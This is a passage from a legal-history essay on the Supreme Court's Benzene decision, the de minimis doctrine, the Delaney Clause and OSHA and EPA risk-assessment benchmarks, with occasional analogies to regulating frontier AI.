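OSHA could also err on the side of protection by using conservative assumptions in interpreting data on carcinogens, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. The Act required it to use the "best available evidence", which did not have to approach scientific certainty. Stevens cited findings OSHA had already made elsewhere as evidence from which an agency could rationally judge the relative importance of a risk. OSHA had calculated that fumes killed more than 200 of 21,000 coke-oven workers each year, and in an experiment on vinyl chloride 100 of 200 animals had died within 11 months.

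Stevens also described monitoring as a "backstop" for OSHA's exposure limit. If OSHA properly set the limit at 5 ppm, it could still require employers to measure the air and provide medical tests for workers exposed to less. OSHA could use the results to check its assumptions and possibly to justify a lower limit. Doctors could also identify unusually susceptible workers so that they could be moved before they suffered permanent damage. The Act expressly allowed OSHA to require medical examinations. An AI regulator would need similar authority from its own statute to build its case from developers' reports.

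### The industry's estimate

The only numerical estimate of the risk in the record came from an industry witness, who calculated that exposure at current levels would cause at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is an annual risk of at most 1 in 90,000 for each worker, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life.

This is half the risk in Stevens's second illustration and 500,000 times the risk in his first. The industry had offered the figure to show that the rule was not worth its cost, but it was much closer to the second illustration, a risk that a reasonable person might call significant.

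The estimate was also shaky, and Marshall listed reasons to think it too low. The witness had assumed that the Ohio workers breathed around 100 ppm. If they breathed less, benzene was more potent than he estimated. He had also assumed that the quarter of those workers whom NIOSH could not trace were alive and would never develop leukemia. He called his own data "lousy" and his result "slightly better than a guess". If the true risk were only twice his estimate, it would match the one-in-a-thousand illustration.

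OSHA could therefore have adopted the figure and argued that 1 in 2,000 was significant, or explained why the real number was higher. Instead, it rejected the estimate and said it had to choose the most protective limit because no safe level had been established. Stevens could not tell whether OSHA thought that more than two lives were at stake, that two were enough, or that the number was irrelevant. Because OSHA had never decided whether two deaths every six years would be significant, he sent the matter back without deciding the question himself.

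### Burger, Powell and Rehnquist

Burger joined all of Stevens's opinion and added a short one about the limits of judicial review. Once OSHA had considered the facts, he wrote, the agency could decide as a matter of policy whether a risk was significant, even if others thought the decision imprudent. He also thought the Act let OSHA leave insignificant, or de minimis, risks alone, writing that "Perfect safety is a chimera." He admitted that it was difficult to say precisely what quantifying a risk sufficiently meant.

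Powell agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk and that a lower limit would substantially reduce it. But he thought OSHA had tried to do so, because it said the hazards justified hundreds of millions of dollars in costs, which implied that they were significant. In his view, OSHA had to use the best known techniques for estimating risk, but it could rely on the weight of expert opinion if none could produce a reasonable numerical estimate. He considered the question close but concluded that OSHA's evidence fell short.

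He also went further than Stevens on cost, arguing that the Act barred standards whose costs were wholly disproportionate to their benefits, because money spent on a tiny risk can't be spent on a larger one. On the industry's estimate, the benzene rule's recurring costs alone were about $100 million per death prevented ($34 million a year for one death every three years). No other justice endorsed this requirement, and a year later the Court rejected a cost-benefit test for such standards in a cotton dust case.

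Justice William Rehnquist blamed Congress. He believed it had used the phrase "to the extent feasible", which he called "a legislative mirage", to avoid choosing between accepting some statistical deaths and imposing heavy costs on industry. He would have struck down the first sentence of section 6(b)(5) as an unconstitutional delegation wherever no safe level was known or feasible. Until Congress acted, OSHA would then have had to choose between setting a completely safe limit and setting none.

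### Marshall's dissent

Marshall, joined by Justices William Brennan, Byron White and Harry Blackmun, called the significant-risk requirement an invention. Congress routinely puts "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into regulatory statutes, he wrote, and the Court had never before used such a clause to override a specific command elsewhere in the same statute. Congress could have written "significant" into the Act but had not.

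Marshall also thought Stevens had misdescribed OSHA's work. The agency had heard 95 witnesses over 17 days and collected more than 50 volumes of evidence. It had found that benzene posed a definite risk above 1 ppm, that the size of the risk was unknown, and that industry could afford the rule. Marshall noted that the Court had not set aside any of those findings.

Marshall's most important argument concerned uncertainty. Leukemia can appear anywhere from two to more than 20 years after exposure, employers had kept few reliable measurements, and the 10 ppm limit was recent, so direct evidence about exposure between 1 and 10 ppm would be unavailable for the foreseeable future. If OSHA had to wait for that evidence, workers would bear the risk. If OSHA produced a number anyway, it would depend on arbitrary assumptions, and Marshall thought presenting it as science would deceive the public.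 Stevens answered that OSHA had rejected the industry's method at least partly because it believed only absolute safety was acceptable, so its failure to quantify the risk did not prove that quantification was impossible.

Marshall predicted that the plurality's approach would "eventually be abandoned". He noted that Congress could reverse it with a new law, but thought it unfair to make workers win the same political battle twice.

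### Counting the votes

Only the result of the case had five votes in the ordinary sense.

| Proposition | Justices in favor | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The benzene limit is invalid | Stevens, Burger, Stewart, Powell, Rehnquist | 5 |
| OSHA must find a significant risk before it sets a standard | Stevens, Burger, Stewart, Powell | 4 |
| OSHA must show that a significant risk is more likely than not | Stevens, Burger, Stewart | 3 |
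| OSHA may regulate a risk that the best available methods cannot quantify | Powell, Marshall, Brennan, White, Blackmun | 5 |
| The costs of a standard must be reasonably related to its benefits | Powell | 1 |
| Congress delegated too much power in section 6(b)(5) | Rehnquist | 1 |

Powell did not join the part of Stevens's opinion that contains the "more likely than not" test, the one-in-a-thousand illustration, the permission to use conservative assumptions and the monitoring backstop. The most quoted passages therefore had the support of three justices.

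Marshall was encouraged to count five votes for regulating risks that no one can quantify, but four of them were dissents, which do not make binding law. Stevens wrote that there was no duty to calculate exact probabilities, which is compatible with the same position, but he never stated it as plainly as Powell did.

The government soon treated the plurality's test as the law. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor considered cotton dust in cottonseed mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and recommended medical surveillance of the workers, but the Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce. A Justice Department brief described the analysis he applied as "mandated" by the Benzene case.

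### Criticism and defense

The Ohio State comment argued that Stevens's limit to significant risks was hard to find in the text of the Act, in which Congress told OSHA to seek "the highest degree of health and safety protection". But it acknowledged the problem that troubled Stevens, since industry was introducing a new toxic substance about every twenty minutes and data on many of them were scarce.

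Dale (1981), in *Avoiding the Use of Cost-Benefits Analysis in the Context of Occupational Safety*, viewed the ruling more favorably. He thought a significant-risk finding was more workable and closer to the Act's purpose than the rule the industry had wanted, which would have required OSHA to quantify both costs and benefits and show that they matched. The case was only a partial victory for the companies, because they defeated the benzene limit but the Court did not adopt the cost-benefit test they had won in the Fifth Circuit.

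Later readers have often made the ruling sound stricter than it was. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) summarized it as holding that OSHA must quantify the risk and then judge whether it is significant. Stevens's constitutional passage, on delegation, refers to quantifying a risk "sufficiently", but his later remarks about straitjackets and exact probabilities weigh against that strict reading, as does Powell's separate opinion. An AI company that cited the case as a general requirement to quantify risk would be relying on the delegation passage and overlooking the rest.

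The fullest recent defense of the decision is *It All Started with Benzene*, in which the law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) argues that the case laid the foundations of modern administrative law, including the presumption that agencies may ignore trivial risks and consider costs unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. He also sees it as the first modern appearance of the major questions doctrine, the rule that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Leske (2026), in *More Major Questions Hypocrisy*, agrees that the doctrine began with this case but thinks the doctrine has since moved power from Congress to the courts.

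Sunstein thinks the plurality opinion is best understood as an application of the "absurdity canon", which lets judges depart from a statute's literal words when following them would produce a result that Congress could not sensibly have wanted. The absurd result would have been enormous spending for tiny benefits, and he believes the ruling has improved regulation by requiring some proportion between the two. This reading defends the result better than it answers Marshall, because a court needs the absurdity canon only when the literal words support the opposite result. It also depends on the benefits being tiny, which OSHA had not established and Stevens declined to decide for it.

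## 1979 to 2017: when agencies may ignore trivial risks

In 1979, in two opinions by Judge Harold Leventhal, the D.C. Circuit adopted the presumption that agencies may ignore trivial risks. Sunstein credits this presumption to the later Benzene case. Lawyers call it the de minimis doctrine, after a Latin maxim meaning that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Chief Justice Burger invoked the maxim in his Benzene opinion. The doctrine matters most where a statute orders an agency to regulate and the agency wants to exempt something.

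### A school boiler and a plastic bottle

*Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) concerned a Clean Air Act program for areas with clean air. Anyone building a "major emitting facility" there first needed a permit, and the Act set the threshold at 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year, depending on the industry. EPA counted what a plant would emit without its pollution controls. On that basis, the heating plant of a large high school could need a permit, and a plant that EPA rated at 100 tons might actually emit less than one ton.

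EPA then tried to shrink the program by exempting plants that would emit less than 50 tons with their controls running. It estimated that such plants would otherwise file 2,400 applications and said the cost of reviewing them would far outweigh the "relatively insignificant" reduction in pollution.

The court rejected EPA's way of counting, which left the exemption with almost no effect. In case EPA tried again, Leventhal explained when an agency may excuse a whole category of people from a statute. It may do so out of administrative necessity, if it lacks the staff, money or time to carry out the statute literally, but an agency that only predicts such trouble has an especially heavy burden to justify the exemption. It may also do so when "the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value". He thought most regulatory statutes implicitly allowed the second kind of exemption unless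 Congress had been "extraordinarily rigid". The agency must prove that the matter is trivial.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), Leventhal applied the idea to a plastic drink bottle. Traces of acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make the plastic, remained in the bottle's walls. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had banned such bottles after the chemical harmed laboratory animals. The food statute defines a "food additive" as almost any substance that may reasonably be expected to end up in food, and FDA can't approve one unless it is shown to be safe.

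Tests sensitive to 10 parts per billion found no acrylonitrile in liquid from Monsanto's newest bottle. FDA's commissioner projected from leakier bottles that some must be there, and wrote that any amount was enough to make it a food additive. He seemed to rely partly on the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that any two substances in contact will diffuse into each other. On that reasoning, every package would be a food additive. Judge Leventhal held that Congress had not meant the law to cover a single stray molecule, and that the commissioner could disregard a leak too small to raise any health concern.

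FDA turned out to be right that some acrylonitrile got from the bottle into the drink. By the time of the decision, instruments could detect acrylonitrile at 0.1 parts per billion, and Monsanto no longer denied it. The court still sent the case back, partly because the commissioner may have banned the bottles in the mistaken belief that he had no choice.

Leventhal let the agency decide whether to exempt a trivial risk. If FDA exempts a substance that the statute literally covers, it must explain why. If it applies the statute as written, it need only find that the substance meets the definition. Courts will not then hear a complaint that it should have made an exception, absent bad faith or something equally extraordinary. An AI developer therefore could not normally use the doctrine to escape a statute by arguing that its model is harmless.

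### How it differs from significant risk and from cost-benefit analysis

A risk may be neither significant nor de minimis, because the two tests place the burden of proof differently. OSHA must prove that a risk is significant before it may regulate, whereas an agency whose statute commands regulation must prove that a risk is trivial before it may decline to regulate.

If a chemical's lifetime risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, and no study could narrow the range, OSHA would probably be unable to regulate it, because the agency could not show that a significant risk was more likely than not. EPA would probably be unable to exempt the same chemical from a statute that required it to control all such chemicals. The outcomes differ because Congress set different defaults.

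Leventhal also distinguished trivial benefits from benefits that cost too much. If a rule costs $500 million a year and prevents one death, many economists would say it is not worth the cost, but preventing that death is still a real benefit of the kind the statute is meant to provide. An agency may skip such a rule only if the particular statute lets it weigh costs. EPA's 50-ton exemption failed this test because EPA had defended it by comparing costs with benefits.

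### The Delaney Clause

Congress came closest to the rigidity Leventhal described when it legislated on cancer. In the 1950s FDA allowed traces of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Representative James Delaney wanted that door "slammed shut and locked", and Congress put his language into the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. Under the Delaney Clause, no additive counts as safe if appropriate tests find that it causes cancer in people or animals. That finding triggers a ban, and the clause allows no less stringent response.

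Congress wrote a similar clause for dyes in 1960. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for FDA, told the House committee that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. If scientists learned how, he said, the administration would ask Congress for the power to set one.

By the 1980s FDA thought it could estimate very small risks well enough to ignore them. In 1986 it approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin, hair and nails, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had calculated that a user's lifetime cancer risk was at worst 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. FDA declared that in general it could treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as de minimis.

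The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and won in *Public Citizen v. Young* (D.C. Circuit, 1987). Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the risks were trivial. He noted that eating one peanut every 250 days would carry a one-in-a-million risk if the peanut contained as much aflatoxin (a natural carcinogen) as FDA permits. But he concluded "with some reluctance" that the clause allowed no exception. The neighboring provision required FDA to weigh many factors for every hazard except cancer, for which the law required a ban. Witnesses had asked the House committee to give FDA the discretion it now claimed, and the committee had refused.

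Williams saw that the result could make people less safe. A manufacturer that couldn't use a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a 1-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect. He also gave two reasons why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule anyway. The public was frightened of cancer, and several members of Congress thought that food and lipstick colors had little value, so they would have expected to lose almost nothing from an overprotective rule. The second reason would not transfer easily to frontier AI, where a ban would give up much greater benefits.

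The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) extended the ruling to food. EPA had found that four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) caused cancer, but it kept allowing their residues in foods such as raisins, tomato products and cottonseed oil because it considered the risk de minimis. The law let EPA permit a carcinogenic residue on raw crops, and the residue could lawfully remain in processed food if its concentration stayed within the raw-food limit. If processing, such as drying, pushed the concentration above that limit, the residue became a food additive and the Delaney Clause banned it.

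EPA complained that this scheme could forbid one pesticide while allowing another that posed a greater cancer risk, and a National Academy of Sciences study supported the point. Judge Mary Schroeder replied that EPA was asking the court to approve a more enlightened system than the one Congress had created, and that only Congress could change it. The ruling also threatened the use of these pesticides on raw crops. According to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, EPA had a policy of canceling the raw-food limit for any pesticide that could not get a processed-food limit.

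Four years later, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, unanimously according to EPA. The Act moved pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause but left the clause in force for other food additives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the Act holds residues in raw and processed food to a single standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". It sets no numerical risk limit, but a House committee wrote that it expected EPA to keep treating a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk as negligible.

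The cutoff that the courts had refused to read into the old clause thus became the working rule for pesticides, with a congressional committee's approval. Congress also let EPA keep some existing limits that were less protective, if a pesticide prevented a greater risk to consumers or if losing it would seriously disrupt the food supply. Under this exception, the risk could not exceed ten times the safe level in any year or twice the safe level over a lifetime.

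An AI statute could define in advance which risks are trivial, as the 1996 Act did for some residues. State AI laws already do this to a small extent by excluding harm from publicly available information.

### Reports about manure

The de minimis doctrine also applies to duties to report. Two federal statutes require anyone who releases more than a set amount of a hazardous substance to report it, one to the federal government and the other to state and local officials. Decomposing manure gives off ammonia and hydrogen sulfide, and large farms exceed the limit of 100 pounds a day for each. In 2008 EPA excused all farms from reporting these gases to the federal government, and all but the largest from reporting them to state and local officials. The agency had never acted on such a report and could not foresee doing so.

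EPA did not call its exemption de minimis, but the poultry industry did, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed it on that basis in *Waterkeeper Alliance v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017). Williams, who had written the dye opinion 30 years earlier, again wrote for the court. EPA's argument depended on the reports being useless, but the comments it had received showed that they were useful. When farmers stir a manure pit before pumping it out, the gases can quickly reach toxic levels, and people have died. EPA could investigate such a release or order changes, whether or not it had done so before.

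The reports were also useful outside EPA. An association of emergency planners described a 911 call at night about a chemical smell. Without reports of local releases, responders have to drive around not knowing whether they are looking for a crashed truck or a leaking plant.

EPA estimated that its exemption would save farms more than $60 million and the government about $8 million over ten years. Williams accepted that the costs might exceed the benefits, but a de minimis exemption required the benefits to be close to nothing. The court struck the exemption down.

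Stender (2020), in *When the Exemption Becomes the Rule*, calls the decision a limited victory for supporters of reporting requirements. She notes that in most earlier environmental cases, courts had let agencies use the doctrine unless the statute was extraordinarily rigid. This statute covered "any release" above the threshold and had no words such as "as appropriate" to give EPA discretion. Supporters of AI incident reporting could still use the court's reasoning. Under it, a regulator that excused developers from reporting because it seldom acted on the reports would also have to show that nobody else could use them.

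### Small risks and large populations

FDA applied its one-in-a-million cutoff to individual risk. The law professor Matthew Adler argues in *Against 'Individual Risk'* (2005) that regulators should base decisions on population risk instead, or on another measure that reflects how many people are exposed. Tests based on individual risk are widespread, and Adler names EPA, FDA and OSHA among the agencies that rely on them.

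If each of the roughly 240 million Americans of 1987 had faced the worst-case risk from Red No. 19, about 27 would have developed cancer from it over their lifetimes. For Orange No. 17, the expected number is about 0.01. FDA treated the two dyes alike because both fell below its cutoff, but only the orange dye is trivial on Adler's measure. A substance exactly at the cutoff could cause 240 cancers in that population.

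Flemming told Congress in 1960 that because people already encountered many carcinogens they could not avoid, it was more important not to add others deliberately. Williams was reassured about how such risks accumulate, because a person would need exposure to more than 2,000 chemicals at the one-in-a-million level to reach a hundredth of an average male smoker's risk. That is true for one person, but the same exposure across 240 million people would cause about 480,000 cancers. Nobody encounters all those chemicals, and agencies' cautious assumptions probably overstate the risks. Still, an agency that exempts hazards one at a time may never notice their combined risk.

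Congress partly addressed this problem in 1996 by requiring EPA to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food and other sources, and to other pesticides with the same toxic effect. It did not require EPA to count the people exposed. The problem also arises when one country's share of a worldwide harm looks small, as in EPA's 2026 claim that vehicle emissions are de minimis.

The best reply to Adler is that agencies have limited attention, so time spent on a dye with a one-in-19-billion risk would have delayed work on something worse. In 1972 Congress told EPA to re-examine older pesticides under modern standards. By September 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service, EPA had done so for about 30% of the active ingredients that manufacturers still wanted to sell, and it expected to finish the rest in 2004, seven years after its deadline.

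The reply is strongest when a matter is obviously trivial. In the D.C. Circuit's *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (2005), a federal office had taken away four of six reserved parking spaces without bargaining with the judges' union, although free parking was always available in the same garage. The labor authority did not want to spend time on such disputes, and the court agreed that it didn't have to. With the dyes, by contrast, Williams pointed out that FDA had needed elaborate animal tests and then a risk assessment to learn that the danger was trivial, so the exemption had required more work than a ban.

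Limited attention is also a reason to rank hazards by the total harm that regulation could prevent, which is close to what Adler recommends. But limited attention doesn't explain why the cutoff should depend on the risk to one person. The doctrine doesn't require measuring individual risk, since a "gain of trivial or no value" could equally refer to the gain for the whole population. Williams expressly declined to decide where the line between trivial and other risks should fall.

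### Small chances of enormous harm

Expected deaths are a less decisive test of whether a risk is trivial when the risk is a small chance of a single catastrophe. Suppose an accident has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 100 million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which no agency would call trivial. Yet the chance that the accident will happen in the next 75 years is only about 1 in 13,000, and an official might reasonably think that too remote to spend money on.

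Leventhal's test does not settle which view is right. He wrote about the gain from regulation, which suggests multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. But neither his case, which was about school boilers, nor the bottle, dye, pesticide and manure cases required judges to consider an unlikely disaster. Wright's footnote on reactor accidents in *Ethyl* came closest to addressing one, but it set no cutoff.

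The burden of proof would matter more than usual here. If experts put the annual chance of the same accident anywhere between one in a billion and one in 10,000, the expected toll ranges from 0.1 to 10,000 deaths a year. An agency required by statute to regulate the hazard could hardly prove that the gain from regulating it was trivial. Without that requirement, the agency would need no exemption and could leave the hazard alone without proving anything about its size.

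## 1983 to 2016: turning "significant" into numbers

After the Benzene decision, OSHA needed a way to show how large a risk was before it regulated. Critics were also attacking other agencies' decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation. Congress provided for an outside study, and a committee of scientists, lawyers and policy experts spent 15 months on it. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, set out four steps for estimating a health risk, and EPA has built its principles into its practice ever since.

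In hazard identification, scientists decide whether a substance can cause a particular illness. In dose-response assessment, they estimate how the rate of illness changes with the amount of exposure. In exposure assessment, they estimate how many people are exposed to the substance, at what level and for how long. In risk characterization, they combine these results into an estimate of the expected harm and explain how uncertain it is.

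The committee wanted agencies to keep this work distinct from deciding what to do about a risk, which involves cost, politics and technology. It opposed moving the scientists into a separate organization because it thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganizing would not fix.

### Benzene again

When OSHA returned to benzene, hazard identification was fairly easy because the evidence by then clearly linked the chemical to leukemia. The dose-response step was harder. In the first case, OSHA could not tell how much benzene the Ohio workers had breathed. Researchers later estimated each worker's exposure from old air samples, filled the gaps by interpolation, and published the results in *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), five months before OSHA issued its new rule. They expressed exposure in ppm-years, so a worker who breathed 10 ppm for four years had 40 ppm-years.

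| Cumulative exposure (ppm-years) | Leukemia deaths, as a multiple of the number expected |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.1 |
| 40 to 199 | 3.2 |
| 200 to 399 | 11.9 |
| 400 or more | 66.4 |

The whole cohort had only nine leukemia deaths, so the individual figures are rough, but the trend is steep. A 45-year career at 10 ppm comes to 450 ppm-years, which is in the top exposure group. The same career at 1 ppm comes to 45 ppm-years, near the bottom of the 40-to-199 group.

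For the exposure step, *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* covers 238,000 workers exposed to benzene and estimates that about 9,600 of them breathed between 1 and 10 ppm and another 370 breathed more than 10 ppm.

OSHA made its own risk estimates from studies of workers. It concluded that 45 years of exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and 45 years at 1 ppm about 10. The 10 ppm estimate was roughly 190 times the industry witness's figure in the first case.

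In September 1987 OSHA adopted the same 1 ppm benzene limit that the Supreme Court had struck down, and this time it survived. The rule also capped short-term exposure at 5 ppm and required monitoring and medical surveillance, according to OSHA's *Benzene* (1987). NIOSH had warned that the 1 ppm average would not give workers the intended protection without a short-term limit. The remaining risk of 10 in 1,000 was still high, but OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because of feasibility, according to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016).

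### From high doses to low ones

Scientists often have good data only on people or animals exposed to a substance at levels far above those an agency wants to regulate. They must then extrapolate, which means using a mathematical model to estimate the risk at doses nobody has studied.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 workers who breathe 100 ppm of some chemical die of cancer because of it, and nobody has studied lower levels. If the risk is proportional to the dose, 1 worker in 1,000 will die at 1 ppm. If the risk rises with the square of the dose, 1 in 100,000 will die. If the body can cope with doses up to some threshold above 1 ppm, nobody will die. All three models fit the evidence at 100 ppm, but only the proportional one produces a risk as large as the one-in-a-thousand risk Justice Stevens used as an illustration.

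Justice Marshall had worried in his Benzene dissent that such numbers would hide arbitrary assumptions. The Red Book committee accepted that the data often could not settle which model was right. It recommended that agencies choose their usual assumptions in advance, publish them as guidelines, and allow exceptions when the evidence on a particular chemical justified them. Such guidelines make it harder for an agency to pick a model because it likes the result, though they don't make the assumptions correct.

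OSHA chooses the model that best fits the data and what scientists know about how the chemical causes harm. It then tests how much the result depends on the assumptions, and outside experts review the work. For carcinogens that damage DNA, OSHA sees reasonable evidence that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low levels.

### One in a thousand

OSHA turned Stevens's one-in-a-thousand illustration into a working benchmark. In its 2014 request for public advice, *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)*, the agency said its general policy is to treat one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant.

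OSHA holds that risks below the benchmark can also be significant. In its 1987 formaldehyde rule, it suggested that a risk approaching six in a million could be. It seldom needs to defend so low a figure, because the lowest feasible limit often leaves a much larger risk. For example, OSHA expected more than 10 lung cancers per 1,000 workers at the hexavalent chromium limit it adopted in 2006. The benchmark applies to each worker's risk, so it is the same whether 400 workers are exposed or two million.

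The 2016 rule on crystalline silica, a dust released by cutting concrete and stone, followed the same approach. About 2.3 million workers were exposed to the dust, according to the Department of Labor. OSHA carried out preliminary and final quantitative risk assessments. In *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* (2016), it concluded that workers exposed at the old limits faced a significant risk of lung disease, cancer and kidney disease, and it cut the limit to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air.

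OSHA expected the rule to prevent more than 600 deaths a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2017). If all 2.3 million workers stayed in their jobs for 45 years, the rule would prevent about 12 deaths per 1,000 workers, well above the benchmark. Industry objectors argued that silica probably causes lung cancer only above a threshold higher than 100 micrograms, the old limit in most industries. The D.C. Circuit upheld OSHA's finding in 2017.

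OSHA appears to still use the benchmark in 2026. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that the figure "persists at the Department of Labor to this day", and the benzene limit in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, is still 1 ppm. Neither Congress nor the Court imposed this policy, so OSHA could change it if it gave adequate reasons.

### EPA's different numbers

EPA settled on smaller figures under the Clean Air Act, which required it to limit hazardous air pollutants so as to leave "an ample margin of safety". In 1985 EPA dropped a plan to tighten its limits on vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic, based on cost and available technology. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, arguing that EPA had to ban all emissions of a pollutant with no known safe level.

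The full D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), usually called the Vinyl Chloride decision. Judge Robert Bork held that EPA must first decide what level of risk is safe, or acceptable, based only on health. He borrowed Stevens's point that "safe" does not mean risk-free. EPA must then add the ample margin of safety, and may consider cost and feasibility at that stage.

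In its 1989 rule on benzene emissions from industrial plants, EPA presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person, someone who breathes the highest estimated concentration for 70 years. It then tried to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost into account. EPA also considered how many people faced each level of risk and how many cancers to expect in total.

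OSHA uses its benchmark to show that a risk is large enough to regulate. EPA had already listed benzene as a hazardous pollutant, so EPA's figures helped decide how strict the standard should be. A worker who spends a career at OSHA's benzene limit faces a risk of about 1 in 100, which is 100 times the 1 in 10,000 that EPA presumes acceptable for a plant's most exposed neighbor. OSHA cannot set a limit lower than is feasible, whereas EPA ignores feasibility when it decides what risk is acceptable.

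In 1990 Congress put one of EPA's numbers, a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, into the statute. Companies must first meet limits based on available technology. If a carcinogen still poses at least that risk to the most exposed person, EPA must consider what more an ample margin of safety requires and issue standards. The D.C. Circuit held in 2008 that these standards need not bring the risk below 1 in a million, so the number triggers regulation but leaves EPA some choice over how strict to be.

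### What proof cost

OSHA took seven years to replace the benzene rule it lost in court. According to the D.C. Circuit's *In Re United Steelworkers of America* (1986), the agency announced an expedited effort in July 1983 and planned to finish by June 1984. By December 1984 it had not published a proposal, and unions asked the court to order one. OSHA published the proposal in December 1985, six days before the judges were to hear the case.

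The court dismissed the unions' petition. It thought OSHA's new 14-month timetable was reasonable and warned that the agency had to develop the rule carefully for it to survive review "this time around". OSHA missed the new target by seven months.

OSHA had meanwhile looked for a faster method. Regulating one substance at a time, it had issued only 24 standards by 1988, and it calculated that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades. In 1989 it issued limits for 428 substances at once, after only 15 months of work. It lowered 212 limits, added 164 and left 52 unchanged. For most substances it looked for studies showing harm at levels the old limits allowed, rather than estimating how many workers would fall ill. It often applied a safety factor, setting the new limit below the levels shown to cause harm to allow for what the studies might have missed.

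Industry groups sued, and so did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions, which thought many of the limits were too weak. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the whole package, although the parties had challenged only 23 of the limits.

Judge Peter Fay wrote that OSHA could combine many substances in one rule, but that each limit needed its own supporting evidence. OSHA had estimated that the whole rule would prevent 683 deaths a year, but had not estimated the risk from most of the individual substances. Its limit for bismuth telluride appeared to be based on one animal study, which found almost no effects at several times the limit. It had cited no studies for vegetable oil mist. Fay accepted that OSHA could make cautious assumptions, but said it had to give reasons for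 them and had not explained how it chose its safety factors.

OSHA replied that scientists had no suitable mathematical models for most substances that cause illnesses other than cancer. Fay pointed out that OSHA had estimated the harm from lead and cotton dust. He also criticized two limits as too weak. OSHA predicted 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at its new limit for vinyl bromide, yet it had not claimed that a stricter limit was infeasible, only that it lacked the time and resources for a detailed analysis.

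Fay thought OSHA had probably shown that most or all of the substances were dangerous at some level, but not that they were dangerous at the levels workers faced. A regulator with a similar AI statute could expect the same objection if it covered several hazards in one rule and proved only that their combined danger was large.

Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". The 1971 limits came back into force. OSHA tried again in 1995 with a list of 60 substances, narrowed it to 20 and then to seven, studied the seven for several years, and issued no rule.

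*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined how long OSHA took to issue 58 significant standards completed between 1981 and 2010. The average was seven years and nine months, and the range was 15 months to 19 years. A standard for butadiene, a chemical used to make rubber, took almost 13 years. Employers could lawfully expose workers to 1,000 ppm until OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) lowered the limit to 1 ppm.

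Risk assessment explains only some of the delay. Experts and officials also blamed shifting priorities and the many procedural requirements added since 1980. Health standards, which usually need dose-response analysis, took six years and four months on average, while safety standards, such as those for scaffolding, took eight and a half years. Deadlines explain part of that difference. When Congress or a court had set a timetable, OSHA took about four years and seven months on average. OSHA had no such deadline at first for hexavalent chromium, and the Third Circuit found its delay unreasonable after nine years without a proposal.

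### The defense of the numbers

Marraro and Marfin (2020), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, describe the Benzene decision as a landmark victory for quantitative risk assessment, which OSHA had resisted. The case is good evidence for their view. When OSHA had to quantify the risk, it found a far larger one than any estimate in the first record, and it set a limit that lasted. Fay also defended requiring explicit reasons, which let outside scientists, Congress and the public catch mistakes.

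But the benzene limit that took effect in 1987 was the same 1 ppm that OSHA had ordered in 1978, and workers exposed above that level carried the extra risk in the meantime. The Synergist raises a different objection, that once officials accept one death per 1,000, they may find it easier to accept two or three.

OSHA argued in 2014 that it does not always need the full calculation. If studies show that a chemical harms 1% to 10% of workers at some exposure, that is 10 to 100 cases per 1,000 workers. When industry cannot feasibly reduce exposure far below that level, the remaining risk is almost certainly significant, and modeling much lower doses adds little. OSHA proposed to extrapolate to lower doses only when the feasible limit was far below the levels known to cause harm.

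The numbers are least useful where nobody has produced the data. OSHA has exposure limits for about 470 substances, while companies make or import more than 7,600 in large quantities, according to EPA records. OSHA took most of its limits from a list that industrial hygienists drew up in 1968, and most have not changed since 1971.

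## 1981 to 2016: whether cost counts in the decision to regulate

The Benzene case left open whether OSHA, after finding a significant risk, also had to show that a limit was worth its cost. Only Justice Powell had said it did. Between 1981 and 2016, the Supreme Court required some agencies to consider cost, allowed others to, and forbade others to, depending on the wording of each statute. Congress eventually changed the wording for toxic chemicals.

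### Cotton dust

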